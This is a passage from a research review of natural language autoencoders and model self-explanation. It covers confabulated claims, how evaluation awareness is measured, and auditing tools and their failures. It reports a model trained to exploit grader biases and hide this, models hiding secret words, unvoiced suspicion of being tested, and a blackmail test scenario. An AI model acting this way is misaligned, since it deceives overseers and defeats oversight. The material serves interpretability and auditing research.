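The formula resembles the rule for posterior odds, with the warm-start odds in place of the prior odds. But the warm-started verbalizer already receives the activation as input, so its odds combine information from the activation with its prior. Real training also stops short of the optimum, and the reconstructor keeps changing. The equal-reward case applies better to swapping one detail for another than to adding a claim, because explanations have a length limit and a claim that contributes nothing takes up room that a useful one could fill.

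### Right themes, wrong names

If a text's theme affects its activation more than a name does, training should correct wrong themes more reliably than wrong names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar pattern in the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. They ran it on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from each explanation, then judge how specific each claim was and whether the text supported it. Zhang and Turner report that 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details, though Haiku sometimes misjudged a claim. The pattern fits the formula, but vague claims are also easier to get right by luck, since far more texts concern Korean history than mention Jungjong.

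Most of the false claims were still related to the text. In one case, the explanation falsely said that a text about Korean historical records referred to "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". That is the Korean title of the *Annals of the Joseon Dynasty*, the best-known record of the period and about the most typical source that such a text could cite.

The researchers also deleted claims from explanations one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. For example, a wrong title in the right field still gives the reconstructor usable information about the field. The differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

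The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often claims made at the final token had appeared at the previous nine. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, and Anthropic's auditors use repetition as a sign of reliability. That is reasonable when the verbalizer has many equally likely names to choose from, because its guesses will then vary from token to token. Repetition should be less informative when one answer dominates, since a verbalizer that associates Joseon records with a single famous title could give that title at all ten tokens.

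### Changing the warm start

Zhang and Turner tested the influence of the warm start by training several NLAs on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the Claude-written descriptions used for the warm start. In one experiment, they added a sentence modeled on a saying of the Roman senator Cato to every description: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with this sentence. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about 12% of the total, the sentence had disappeared from all of them.

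In another, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by likening a list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". After 100 steps, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. At the end, 2 of 1,000 explanations mentioned it, neither with affection.

These results fit the formula. A sentence that is the same for every activation gives the reconstructor no information. Because these NLAs can write at most 150 tokens, it also displaces text that would earn a reward. Even if the warm start favoured the Carthage sentence by 999 to 1, a reward advantage of $6.9\beta$ for leaving it out would cancel those odds. The experiments show that reconstruction training can remove a strong habit from the warm start when the habit carries no information and takes up space.

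Zhang and Turner started one NLA from deliberately false descriptions. The unwanted content in its explanations differed for each text and was usually related to that text. They had Claude Opus 4.8 split explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and score each claim, with partial credit for those that were somewhat true.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after training | True claims after warm start | True claims after training |
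|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in reconstruction between the two verbalizers, so they earned almost the same reward. However, their shares of true claims still differed tenfold because of their different warm starts.

Even in the false descriptions, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly. One test text describes strength exercises and breaks off at "exer". The normal NLA called it marketing for rehabilitation equipment for the elderly, and the NLA with the false start called it a book about exercise, but both quoted "exer".

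Reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the end of an explanation. *Some observations about NLA explanations* examined about 40,000 explanations from the released NLA for Gemma 3 12B. Nearly all had three parts: the kind of document, a quotation from it, and the final token. The warm-start prompt probably influenced this format, since it invited quotations and required the last item to describe the end of the text. Removing the part about the final token made reconstruction much worse, while removing both of the others did little harm. The reward may therefore influence the last part strongly and the other two, where the invented quotations and plots appear, much less.

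The normal NLA's share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6%. A pull toward the warm start would have kept it near 21%, so something in the reconstruction training must have favoured false claims. Several nearly correct claims may help the reconstructor more than one safe claim. For example, the three wrong names in the explanation about Jonn Hart contain fragments of "Grizzell" that could together bring the rebuilt vector closer to the right one. Nobody has tested this, but if it is right, the reward would encourage such errors whatever the prior.

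### False claims and better reconstruction

Lek and colleagues studied the same question over the course of training. Their judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, labels each claim supported, contradicted or unsupported. Reasonable inferences count as supported, and the judge must quote the source to label a claim supported or contradicted. It skips claims about the model's computation and predictions about how the text will continue. The main measure, called assertion risk, is the share of assessed claims that are contradicted or unsupported. A second measure is the share of the explanation's tokens in those claims.

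In the four NLAs Anthropic released, assertion risk ranged from 76% for Gemma-3-27B to 93% for Qwen2.5-7B, and false or unsupported claims took up 55% to 75% of the text. Lek and colleagues also trained their own NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, using Anthropic's released settings. Assertion risk rose as the FVE rose. The two measures were up to 11 percentage points higher late in training than after the warm start.

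The reported correlations between the FVE and a "confabulation index" are 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. These figures overstate the link between the FVE and confabulation, because half of the index counts writing defects such as repetition and unfinished sentences, which increased by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation. Any two quantities that both rise during a training run will also correlate strongly. The rise in assertion risk is better evidence than the correlations.

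The explanations became more informative during the same period. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that called for different answers to the same question. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" would be such a pair if the question were who lent the book. Without an explanation, the judge could only guess between two answers. With an explanation from the warm-started verbalizer, it gave the right answer a geometric mean probability of about 60% to 67%, depending on the model. Later in training, this rose to between 68% and 82%. Explanations can evidently become more useful to a reader even as more of their claims are false. An invented quotation, for instance, may still have the right tense, tone and kind of speaker.

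Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They take this as a sign that reinforcement learning probably doesn't reward confabulation directly. The experiments by Zhang and Turner help narrow down why the results differ.

| | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Lek and colleagues | Zhang and Turner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target models | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-7B |
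| Writer of the warm-start descriptions | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Claude |
| Length of explanations | Up to about 500 tokens | Up to 150 tokens | Up to 150 tokens |
| False claims during training | Roughly flat | Rising | Rising |

A weaker writer for the warm-start descriptions or a stricter judge might explain the rise that Lek and colleagues found. Their judge counts a claim against the NLA if the source doesn't support it, even if nothing in the source contradicts it, so the score could rise just because explanations become more specific. But Zhang and Turner used Claude as both writer and judge and also found a clear decline in true claims, so the writer and judge are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

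The two studies of open models both used small target models, Anthropic's public training code and the 150-token limit. A tight limit could plausibly matter because each phrase then has to contribute more to the reconstruction, which favours phrases that move the vector in a useful direction over ones that are true but redundant. Anthropic also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm for its Claude NLAs, according to *Some observations about NLA explanations*. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear whether NLAs for the largest models would show the same rise.

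### How much comes from the prior

There is good evidence that NLAs fill gaps from their priors. Their false claims mostly fit the topic, and changing the warm start changes the false details they produce. There is less evidence that they tend toward the most typical answer. "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" is a typical guess, but "Gellell" isn't a typical surname. These studies didn't compare how common the false details are with how common the true ones are, which would be necessary to show a general tendency toward typical answers. The decline in true claims during training also suggests that the reward itself causes some errors.

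However, several results show that NLA explanations include unusual content when the activation contains it. The most extensive results concern evaluation awareness, meaning a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Researchers can't observe this suspicion directly, but they can change conditions that should strengthen or weaken it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response by Claude Opus 4.6. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if a grading model found a clear reference to a test in any of the 50 explanations. Two researchers graded 186 explanations by hand, and the grading model agreed with them 97% of the time.

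The first comparison was between test transcripts and ordinary use. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware of being tested, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never voiced a suspicion. Anthropic reports rates of 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% for a test of destructive actions, and less than 1% for real conversations. Among 50 internal coding transcripts, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations. The threshold is sensitive. If the 50 tokens were independent, a rate of 26% would require only about 0.6% of explanations to mention testing, since $1-0.994^{50}\approx 0.26$.

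Next, they steered the model by adding or subtracting a direction associated with being tested. They had found the direction by comparing activations on a prompt that announced a test with activations on a matched control prompt. On all six evaluations, measured awareness rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

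A fixed tendency to mention tests would not produce these changes. But a verbalizer that recovered the text and made its own classification of it as a test or not could produce many of them, because rewriting a prompt and switching from a benchmark to real use both change the text. One explanation that counted as aware contained the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format", which could reflect the verbalizer's own familiarity with the benchmark. Steering is better evidence because it leaves the prompt unchanged, though it can alter the response. Adding the direction shows only that the verbalizer can report it when it is strong. The drop after subtracting it is more informative because it suggests that the original readings depended on something already in the activations.

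The method also missed suspicions that Claude wrote down. In a test that gave Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, Claude voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the NLA measure counted as aware. Some of the misses occurred because the measure sampled only fifty tokens from responses that run to thousands. But even the explanations at tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. Either the activations there no longer held the suspicion, or the verbalizer described something more ordinary instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

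Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report a cleaner test in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used 12 models, three fine-tuned copies of each of four open models. Each copy was trained to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without ever saying the word. They explained the copies' activations with Anthropic's released verbalizers, which had not been trained on these copies. On four prompts that asked for the secret word, the three copies of a model processed identical text. The explanations named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%.

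The text and the verbalizer's weights were the same across the copies, so the right word must have come from the activations. This is strong evidence that NLAs do more than guess from context. However, the fine-tuning probably left a strong trace of the word, as with the secret-keeping models that oracles read. The words are also common, so the verbalizer's prior does little to suppress them. Recovering a rare idea from a faint trace would be a harder test.

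### An audit where the explainer may have known the answer

The verbalizer's weights are harder to rule out as a source of its explanations in the audit of the altered Claude Haiku 3.5. The invented Oxford study listed 52 biases that grading models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Anthropic's researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide this. The verbalizer started from this model, so it could have named the study from memory. The reconstructor started from the same weights, which probably already linked phrases about biased grading models to the matching activations. If so, the verbalizer could earn a reward by mentioning the study.

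Some details suggest that the activations contributed to the explanations. Mentions of the study and related ideas generally became more common as the NLA trained. In successful audits, they appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn, where earlier work had often found features for biased grading models. NLAs for a later layer often described individual biases but never the idea of a biased grading model, which matches earlier work that found no such feature at that layer. If those NLAs also started from the altered model, recall alone would not explain the difference between layers.

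The verbalizer could still be recalling the study's name rather than reading it from the activation. The activation might contain only "add chocolate to please the grader", and a verbalizer that had memorized the link could supply "Oxford" from that cue, as Li and colleagues' decoder supplied a country from a name. The mentions also spiked halfway through training for reasons the researchers don't understand, so the rise is weak evidence either way.

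The audit's success rate doesn't show whether the NLA read the activations accurately. An auditing agent succeeded if it established that the model knew its biases as a documented phenomenon. The NLA started as a copy of that model, so if it names the study, that is evidence of the knowledge even if it ignores the activation. The NLA's advantage over a sparse autoencoder may also come partly from its starting weights rather than from reading activations better. The researchers trained the sparse autoencoder on generic data, so it inherited none of the altered model's weights, and it had features for individual biases but none for the general idea.

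One could test this by running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5. If it named the study there too, the name must have come from its weights. One could also start an NLA from the ordinary model and apply it to the altered one, as Torrielli and colleagues did with the secret words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between versions of a model, though they didn't study this carefully. This verbalizer's weights would contain nothing about an Oxford study, so its explanations might mention only an unusual wish to please a grader. That finding would be vaguer, but the auditor could be more confident that it came from the activation.

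## Models explaining their own processing

When asked how it reached an answer, a model will usually give a clear and sensible account. That account might draw on the computation that produced the answer, or it might be the explanation people usually give in such cases. Its plausibility doesn't show which, because an explanation learned from human writing should sound sensible whether or not it is true. Psychologists have faced the same problem with people. One of their tests was to ask an outsider for the same explanation, and researchers now use a version of this test on models.

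### Reasons an outsider would also give

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer brought it up.

In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs and later had to name, for example, a detergent. The pair "ocean-moon" was meant to bring "Tide" to mind, and on average such pairs raised the frequency of the target words from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the pairs as a reason, and instead offered explanations like "Tide is the best-known detergent". Some of these explanations may have been true, since about half of the students who gave a target word would presumably have given it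 anyway. But the explanations couldn't be used to tell those students from the ones the word pairs had influenced.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a response by judging what would plausibly cause such a response, rather than by consulting a memory of their own thinking. This amounts to answering from a prior. The best evidence came from outsiders who only read a description of an experiment. In the word-pair study, the outsiders' judgments of which pairs would have an effect correlated positively with the students' own reports, but both correlated slightly negatively with the real effects. In a third study, students read an extract from a novel with or without a graphic description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact, and those who hadn't read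 it predicted much the same.

This account also predicts that people will be right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one, so an accurate report is not enough to show that someone has looked inward. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that their studies have limits. They deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some people may have denied a position effect to avoid looking foolish. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because it was very widely cited but no research programme had continued the work.

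### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a similar mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model from interpretable features and traced which features influenced which others as it computed 36+59.

The model used two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer. Features for "add something near 57" fed into a feature for "add something near 36 to something near 60", which fed into "the sum is near 92". The other path found the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 acted like an entry in a memorised table and activated "the sum ends in 5". The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so combining the two results gives the right answer.

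When asked how it got 95, Claude replied that it had added the ones (6+9=15), "carried the 1", and then added the tens (3+5+1=9). Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer within this conversation and found the same features as before. The reply is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But in the traced computation, the tens digit of 95 depends on the rough estimate, not on a carried digit.

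Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to add through a separate process. Almost any person or model would describe the schoolbook method if asked how they added 36 and 59, so we would expect Claude's reply from a model with no access to its own computation.

This is only one example, and the method gives its developers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. But they confirmed that the last-digit feature affects the model's output. This feature is also active when Claude completes a journal citation whose year follows from the volume number. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the year from 1995 to 1998, as expected from the table entry. Other models don't seem to use the schoolbook method either. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose in *Language Models Use Trigonometry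 to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating those helices. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that uses circular representations. If these models also said they used the schoolbook method, they would probably be making the same error.

### Detecting an injected concept

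Checking a self-report requires knowing the model's internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this by adding a known state himself. To get a vector for a word such as "dust", he recorded a model's activations on "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, added the vector in some trials, and asked whether the model detected anything.

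At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one, though a model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of producing no false alarms. The prompt was the same with and without an injection, so the text couldn't have revealed the concept. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from seeing the word in its own output. The injected vectors didn't make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward "yes" doesn't explain the result. This is good evidence that the model had some access to its own state, but that access was unreliable, and the experiment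 was quite unlike normal use.

Successful reports also contained details that nobody could verify. When Lindsey injected "constellations", Claude described "Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly" in its processing. In another experiment, he put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called the word an accident, but it was more likely to accept the word as intended if he had injected the matching vector earlier in the conversation. In the published examples of this, Claude also made up a reason for having thought of the word. The injection influenced whether Claude accepted the word, but the reason it gave must have come from somewhere else.

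Wrong answers can show where such content comes from. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the main experiment on Qwen and Llama models, which often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Random errors would have been spread over many words, so this is a case of prior-driven error. The models seem to have detected the injection and given a default answer when they couldn't identify the concept.

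"Apple" makes up only 0.003% of the words in the large text collection used for comparison, so the default isn't simply a common word. It may be a typical answer when someone has to name a thing at random, which could be tested by asking the same models to name a word without any injection. Lindsey's results hint at this, since a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals sometimes reported thoughts that nobody had injected, most often naming "apple" and "elephant". A correct answer of "apple" should therefore count for much less than a correct answer of "dust".

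A model can detect an injected concept without identifying it, so detection and identification need separate scores. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) measures identification by forcing the reply to begin with words like "I notice something about" and grading only whether the reply names the right concept.

Detection rates also depend on how readily a model answers "yes". *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing the internal directions associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Even then, a "yes" was about nine times as likely with an injection as without one, so much of the original failure looks like a bias against reporting injections. Prompt wording also matters, but its effect is inconsistent. Adding a document favourable to introspection cut Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9% but helped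 Qwen-32B.

### Whether another model could explain it as well

People can tell that they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it from outward signs. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access, a way of knowing one's own state that outsiders lack. Researchers test for it in a language model by training the model to answer questions about itself and training a second model on the same questions and answers. If the second model does equally well, the answers do not require privileged access. Outsiders' guesses led to the same conclusion about people's explanations of their own choices.

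*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) gave early evidence that the target model can have an advantage in predicting its own behaviour. Models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations did better than other models fine-tuned to predict it. But the target could do better without introspection, because similar models tend to predict each other well and the target is more similar to itself than any other model is.

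Song and colleagues (2025) therefore set a stricter test in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked 21 open models about grammar and word prediction, where the probabilities a model assigns to text directly measure what it has learned. They then checked whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. They found no evidence that the models had privileged access to their own knowledge.

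This test could miss real self-access. If identical twins were always hungry at the same times, either one's report would predict the other's hunger perfectly, even though both had felt their own. Similarly, a self-report has less room to show an advantage when the two models are more alike. Lindsey accepts that a model predicts itself better than other models predict it, and attributes this to the model's access to its own learned abstractions, but he doesn't think it shows explicit awareness of its own processing.

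*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models could report their sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. The models wrote sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs, and were sometimes told to make them factual or crazy. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a different model that saw the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature just as accurately.

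The strongest evidence for self-access comes from training models on facts about their internals. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to take a vector from Llama-3.1-8B and describe what it represents. They trained the models on features from a sparse autoencoder and tested them on new features and on whole activations. For features, a language model rated how closely each description matched a reference label. For whole activations, the score was the correlation between the activity predicted from a description and the activity observed. Both scores are scaled to 100.

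| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with vectors already aligned | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without alignment | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

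The target beats Qwen and the much larger Llama 70B, so general ability can't explain its advantage. But Llama-3-8B does equally well, which suggests that the advantage comes from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. Part of the gap also comes from translating vectors between models' formats. Aligning the vectors beforehand nearly tripled the 70B model's score on whole activations. Looking up the most similar training feature beat Qwen on that test.

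Translation matters less when the question is about text. Li, Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint. Qwen was exactly right 83% of the time and Llama 58%. Without this training, Qwen was right only 9% of the time and nearly always defaulted to reporting that its answer would stay the same. With only two explainers, the comparison can't show whether Qwen did better because it has access to its own processing or because it is more similar than Llama to the model being explained.

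Training a model to explain itself also changes the model. The training explanations describe the original model, so a model that had only memorised facts about the original should explain it better than its current self. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) compare how well the explanations fit each version in *Introspective Coupling*. They report that the explanations follow the changes in the model's behaviour, even though the training explanations stay fixed. Memorisation alone does not easily account for this, so it is some of the better evidence that trained self-reports depend on the model's current state.

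### Predicting what an edit would change

Explanations can also be judged by whether they help someone predict what a model will do. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this. An AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, mostly to real user prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script that contained the function `randomNum(max, min)`. It wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9. The function picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so it returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma made this error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

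Each question in the benchmark describes an edit and asks whether it would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, Karvonen and colleagues used only edits that changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. The correct answer comes from running the edited prompt, so scoring doesn't require judging which explanation sounds right.

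One of their cases closely resembles the stockings. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses when the show was first in the list, but in only 4 when it was last. Its written reasoning said that the show "was a big hit". Position mattered much more than popularity, though popularity is a plausible reason and an outsider would probably have suggested it too.

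Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to answer the benchmark's questions about themselves. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the same transcripts. As a cross-model control, they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on roughly 24,000 questions about each model. Each target's behaviour was predicted as well by the other model as by the target itself. This conflicts with what Li, Guo and colleagues found for hints with the same two models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model's advantage in predicting itself may be fragile, or may take more data to appear when the questions are so varied. A model would have to learn what the target usually does, which they call a "behavioral prior", before it could benefit from any private signal.

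Open-ended explanations did worse. When Qwen3-8B explained its behaviour without special training, its explanations didn't help other models predict the effects of edits. After it was trained on the agent's findings, its explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, however, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that self-explanations from all the models they tested improved predictions, and the best corrected about a third of the errors. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Mayne and colleagues had models explain classifications of data in tables, where a short rule can cover many cases, while Karvonen and colleagues selected unexpected behaviour. An explanation that repeats the usual reason should do well on the first kind of task and badly on the second.

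Tools that read activations didn't help on this benchmark either. On the questions about Gemma, Opus 4.8 scored an AUROC of 0.814 with the transcript alone, 0.810 with an Activation Oracle, 0.808 with an NLA and 0.812 with a sparse autoencoder. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. The NLA explanations that Opus examined stated the causal link in only three of 479 questions where the edit mattered.

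In one failure, Gemma had to request a streamer's channel goals but had no channel name, so it used "xqc", copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA explanations mentioned famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had chosen the name because xQc is famous. Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference, although it had slightly favored the right answer when given only the transcript.

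These results seem at odds with the success of similar tools on models that hide a secret word. Karvonen and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model to hide something leaves content in its activations that is not in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever is out of place. The cause of ordinary behaviour, however, is usually already in the prompt.

They also question how much NLAs contribute to finding explanations. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 a description of the Russian replies to English prompts, without mentioning the cause. In 9 of 10 attempts, Claude's first guess was the faulty training data that researchers had eventually found. This doesn't show that the NLA was guessing, but it means the NLA's correct diagnosis isn't strong evidence that it extracted information an outsider couldn't have worked out.

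The benchmark doesn't let predictors alter the target's activations, because that would come close to running the experiment they are supposed to predict. It also covers only causes that an edit to the prompt can reveal, which may exclude the target's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) argues that activation methods can still add to a model's written reasoning by identifying which internal representations carry an edit's effect to the output. Its evidence so far comes from one setting and one kind of intervention.

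## Why accurate reconstruction does not show that the claims are true

Unlike a model's account of its own reasoning, an NLA explanation comes with a measure of its quality, the reconstruction score, which developers and users of NLAs mostly rely on. But a false name scores as well as the true one if both lead the reconstructor to the same vector, as in the example of Sejong and Jungjong. False details that the verbalizer fills in from its prior are likely to score as well as the true ones, because it relies on its prior most when the activation holds little information about the true detail.

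### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto tested how much the reconstruction depends on each claim. A language model rewrites an explanation $z$ so that a single claim $c$ changes, for example by swapping one name for another. The reconstructor then rebuilds the activation from both versions, and the drop in the score is

$$\Delta\tilde r(c)=\tilde r(z)-\tilde r(z_{\neg c}),\qquad \tilde r=\frac{\cos(\hat h,h)-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}.$$

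$z_{\neg c}$ is the explanation with the claim changed, $\cos(\hat h,h)$ is the similarity between the rebuilt and original activations, and the floor is the average similarity between rebuilt activations and unrelated ones. The normalised score $\tilde r$ is therefore 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match in direction. A claim is "grounded" if changing it lowers the score by more than a set threshold. Being grounded is separate from being true, since the reconstruction can depend on a false claim or ignore a true one.

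On ordinary web text, explanations from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had a normalised score of 0.84. But only 2.1% of the 1,517 specific claims Dingeto tested were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. For nearly all the other claims, a different detail would have scored about as well.

These figures depend on clean edits. The first language model Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68.4% of the time. It often also rewrote the surrounding text, which inflated the share of grounded claims about sevenfold. The model used for the final results made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

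Dingeto warns that 2% is a lower bound, because reconstruction is not very sensitive. In a control that added candidate topics to an explanation and ranked them by the resulting score, a topic known to be in the activation came first only 28% of the time. If the claim test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share of grounded claims would be about 7.5%, which is still a small minority.

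The high score seems to come from the general meaning of the text. Paraphrasing an explanation lowered the score only from 0.84 to 0.75, and masking words like "the" and "of" lowered it to 0.72. Masking the content words lowered it to 0.04. (Some of that collapse may come from losing the snippet about the final token, which matters a great deal to reconstruction in the NLA for Gemma.)

Even when a claim affects the score, a well-chosen false claim can score almost as well as a true one. In a small model trained to keep certain words readable, Dingeto replaced true words in the explanations with false ones. A random false word lowered the normalised score by 0.173, from about 0.30, but the false word that scored best lowered it by only 0.022. Claims that come from a prior usually fit the topic, so they should lower the score less than random ones do. The score would then be least useful for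 detecting the errors that readers are most likely to believe.

### Details that are missing and details that go unread

A verbalizer may get a detail wrong because the activation doesn't hold it or because the verbalizer fails to report it. For the released NLA, Dingeto concluded that most of the specifics were missing from the activation. Linear probes recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy after correction for guessing, compared with about 18% for the general meaning. A probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so the low accuracy shows only that the details are hard to extract.

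No single activation has to contain these details, because the target model's later layers can attend to earlier tokens. Dingeto took 316 false claims for which the true value was a single token and applied the target model's output layer to its activations, a technique called the logit lens. At the layer the NLA reads, the true value was among the 50 most likely tokens for 0.6% of these claims. Near the end of the network, this rose to 10.1%. An auditor might therefore recover some missing details from another layer, but most didn't appear at any layer.

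In other cases the information is available and the explainer doesn't report it. Dingeto trained small models on synthetic stories about a marketplace. Probes could read some details 55% to 72% of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a similar failure in question-answering decoders. The researchers fine-tuned oracles on models hiding a secret word, expecting them to get better at reading those models, but the oracles stopped reporting the word. An ordinary oracle could still recover it from the same models, and a linear probe could find it inside the fine-tuned oracle, so the fine-tuned oracle was suppressing information it had received.

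Training may not fix these failures, even though stating a detail that is in the activation should improve the reconstruction. Any word can convey that detail, including a false one, if the reconstructor has learned what the word stands for.

### Private codes

Dingeto calls false wording of this kind a private code. In one synthetic story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The activation came from before both events, so it couldn't contain either. The explanation scored 0.94.

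| Detail | In the story | In the explanation | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Later activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false details, "market", "mirror" and "paint", and hardly at all on the one true detail. "Paint" is the clearest case of a code. The activation held no information about the later activity, so the two models were apparently using that part of the sentence to pass on something else. Codes appeared in all five of Dingeto's standard training runs on synthetic data.

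Replacing the reconstructor with one that never saw the verbalizer's output during training can expose a code. When Dingeto did this, the share of coded details that were grounded fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded. If the new reconstructor had simply been worse, its reconstructions should have depended less on the true claims too.

A private code is a structured error that doesn't come from a prior. Unlike a default answer, which stays much the same whatever the activation holds, a code has to vary with the activation to help the reconstructor. The swap can help tell them apart. Changing a default answer should have little effect on the reconstruction with either reconstructor, while changing a code should affect it only with the one trained alongside the verbalizer. Changing a near miss, such as the title of the wrong Korean chronicle, should affect it with both,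 because the title still gives any reader the right field. "Shell" in the table behaves like a default answer, although one example isn't enough to show that it was one.

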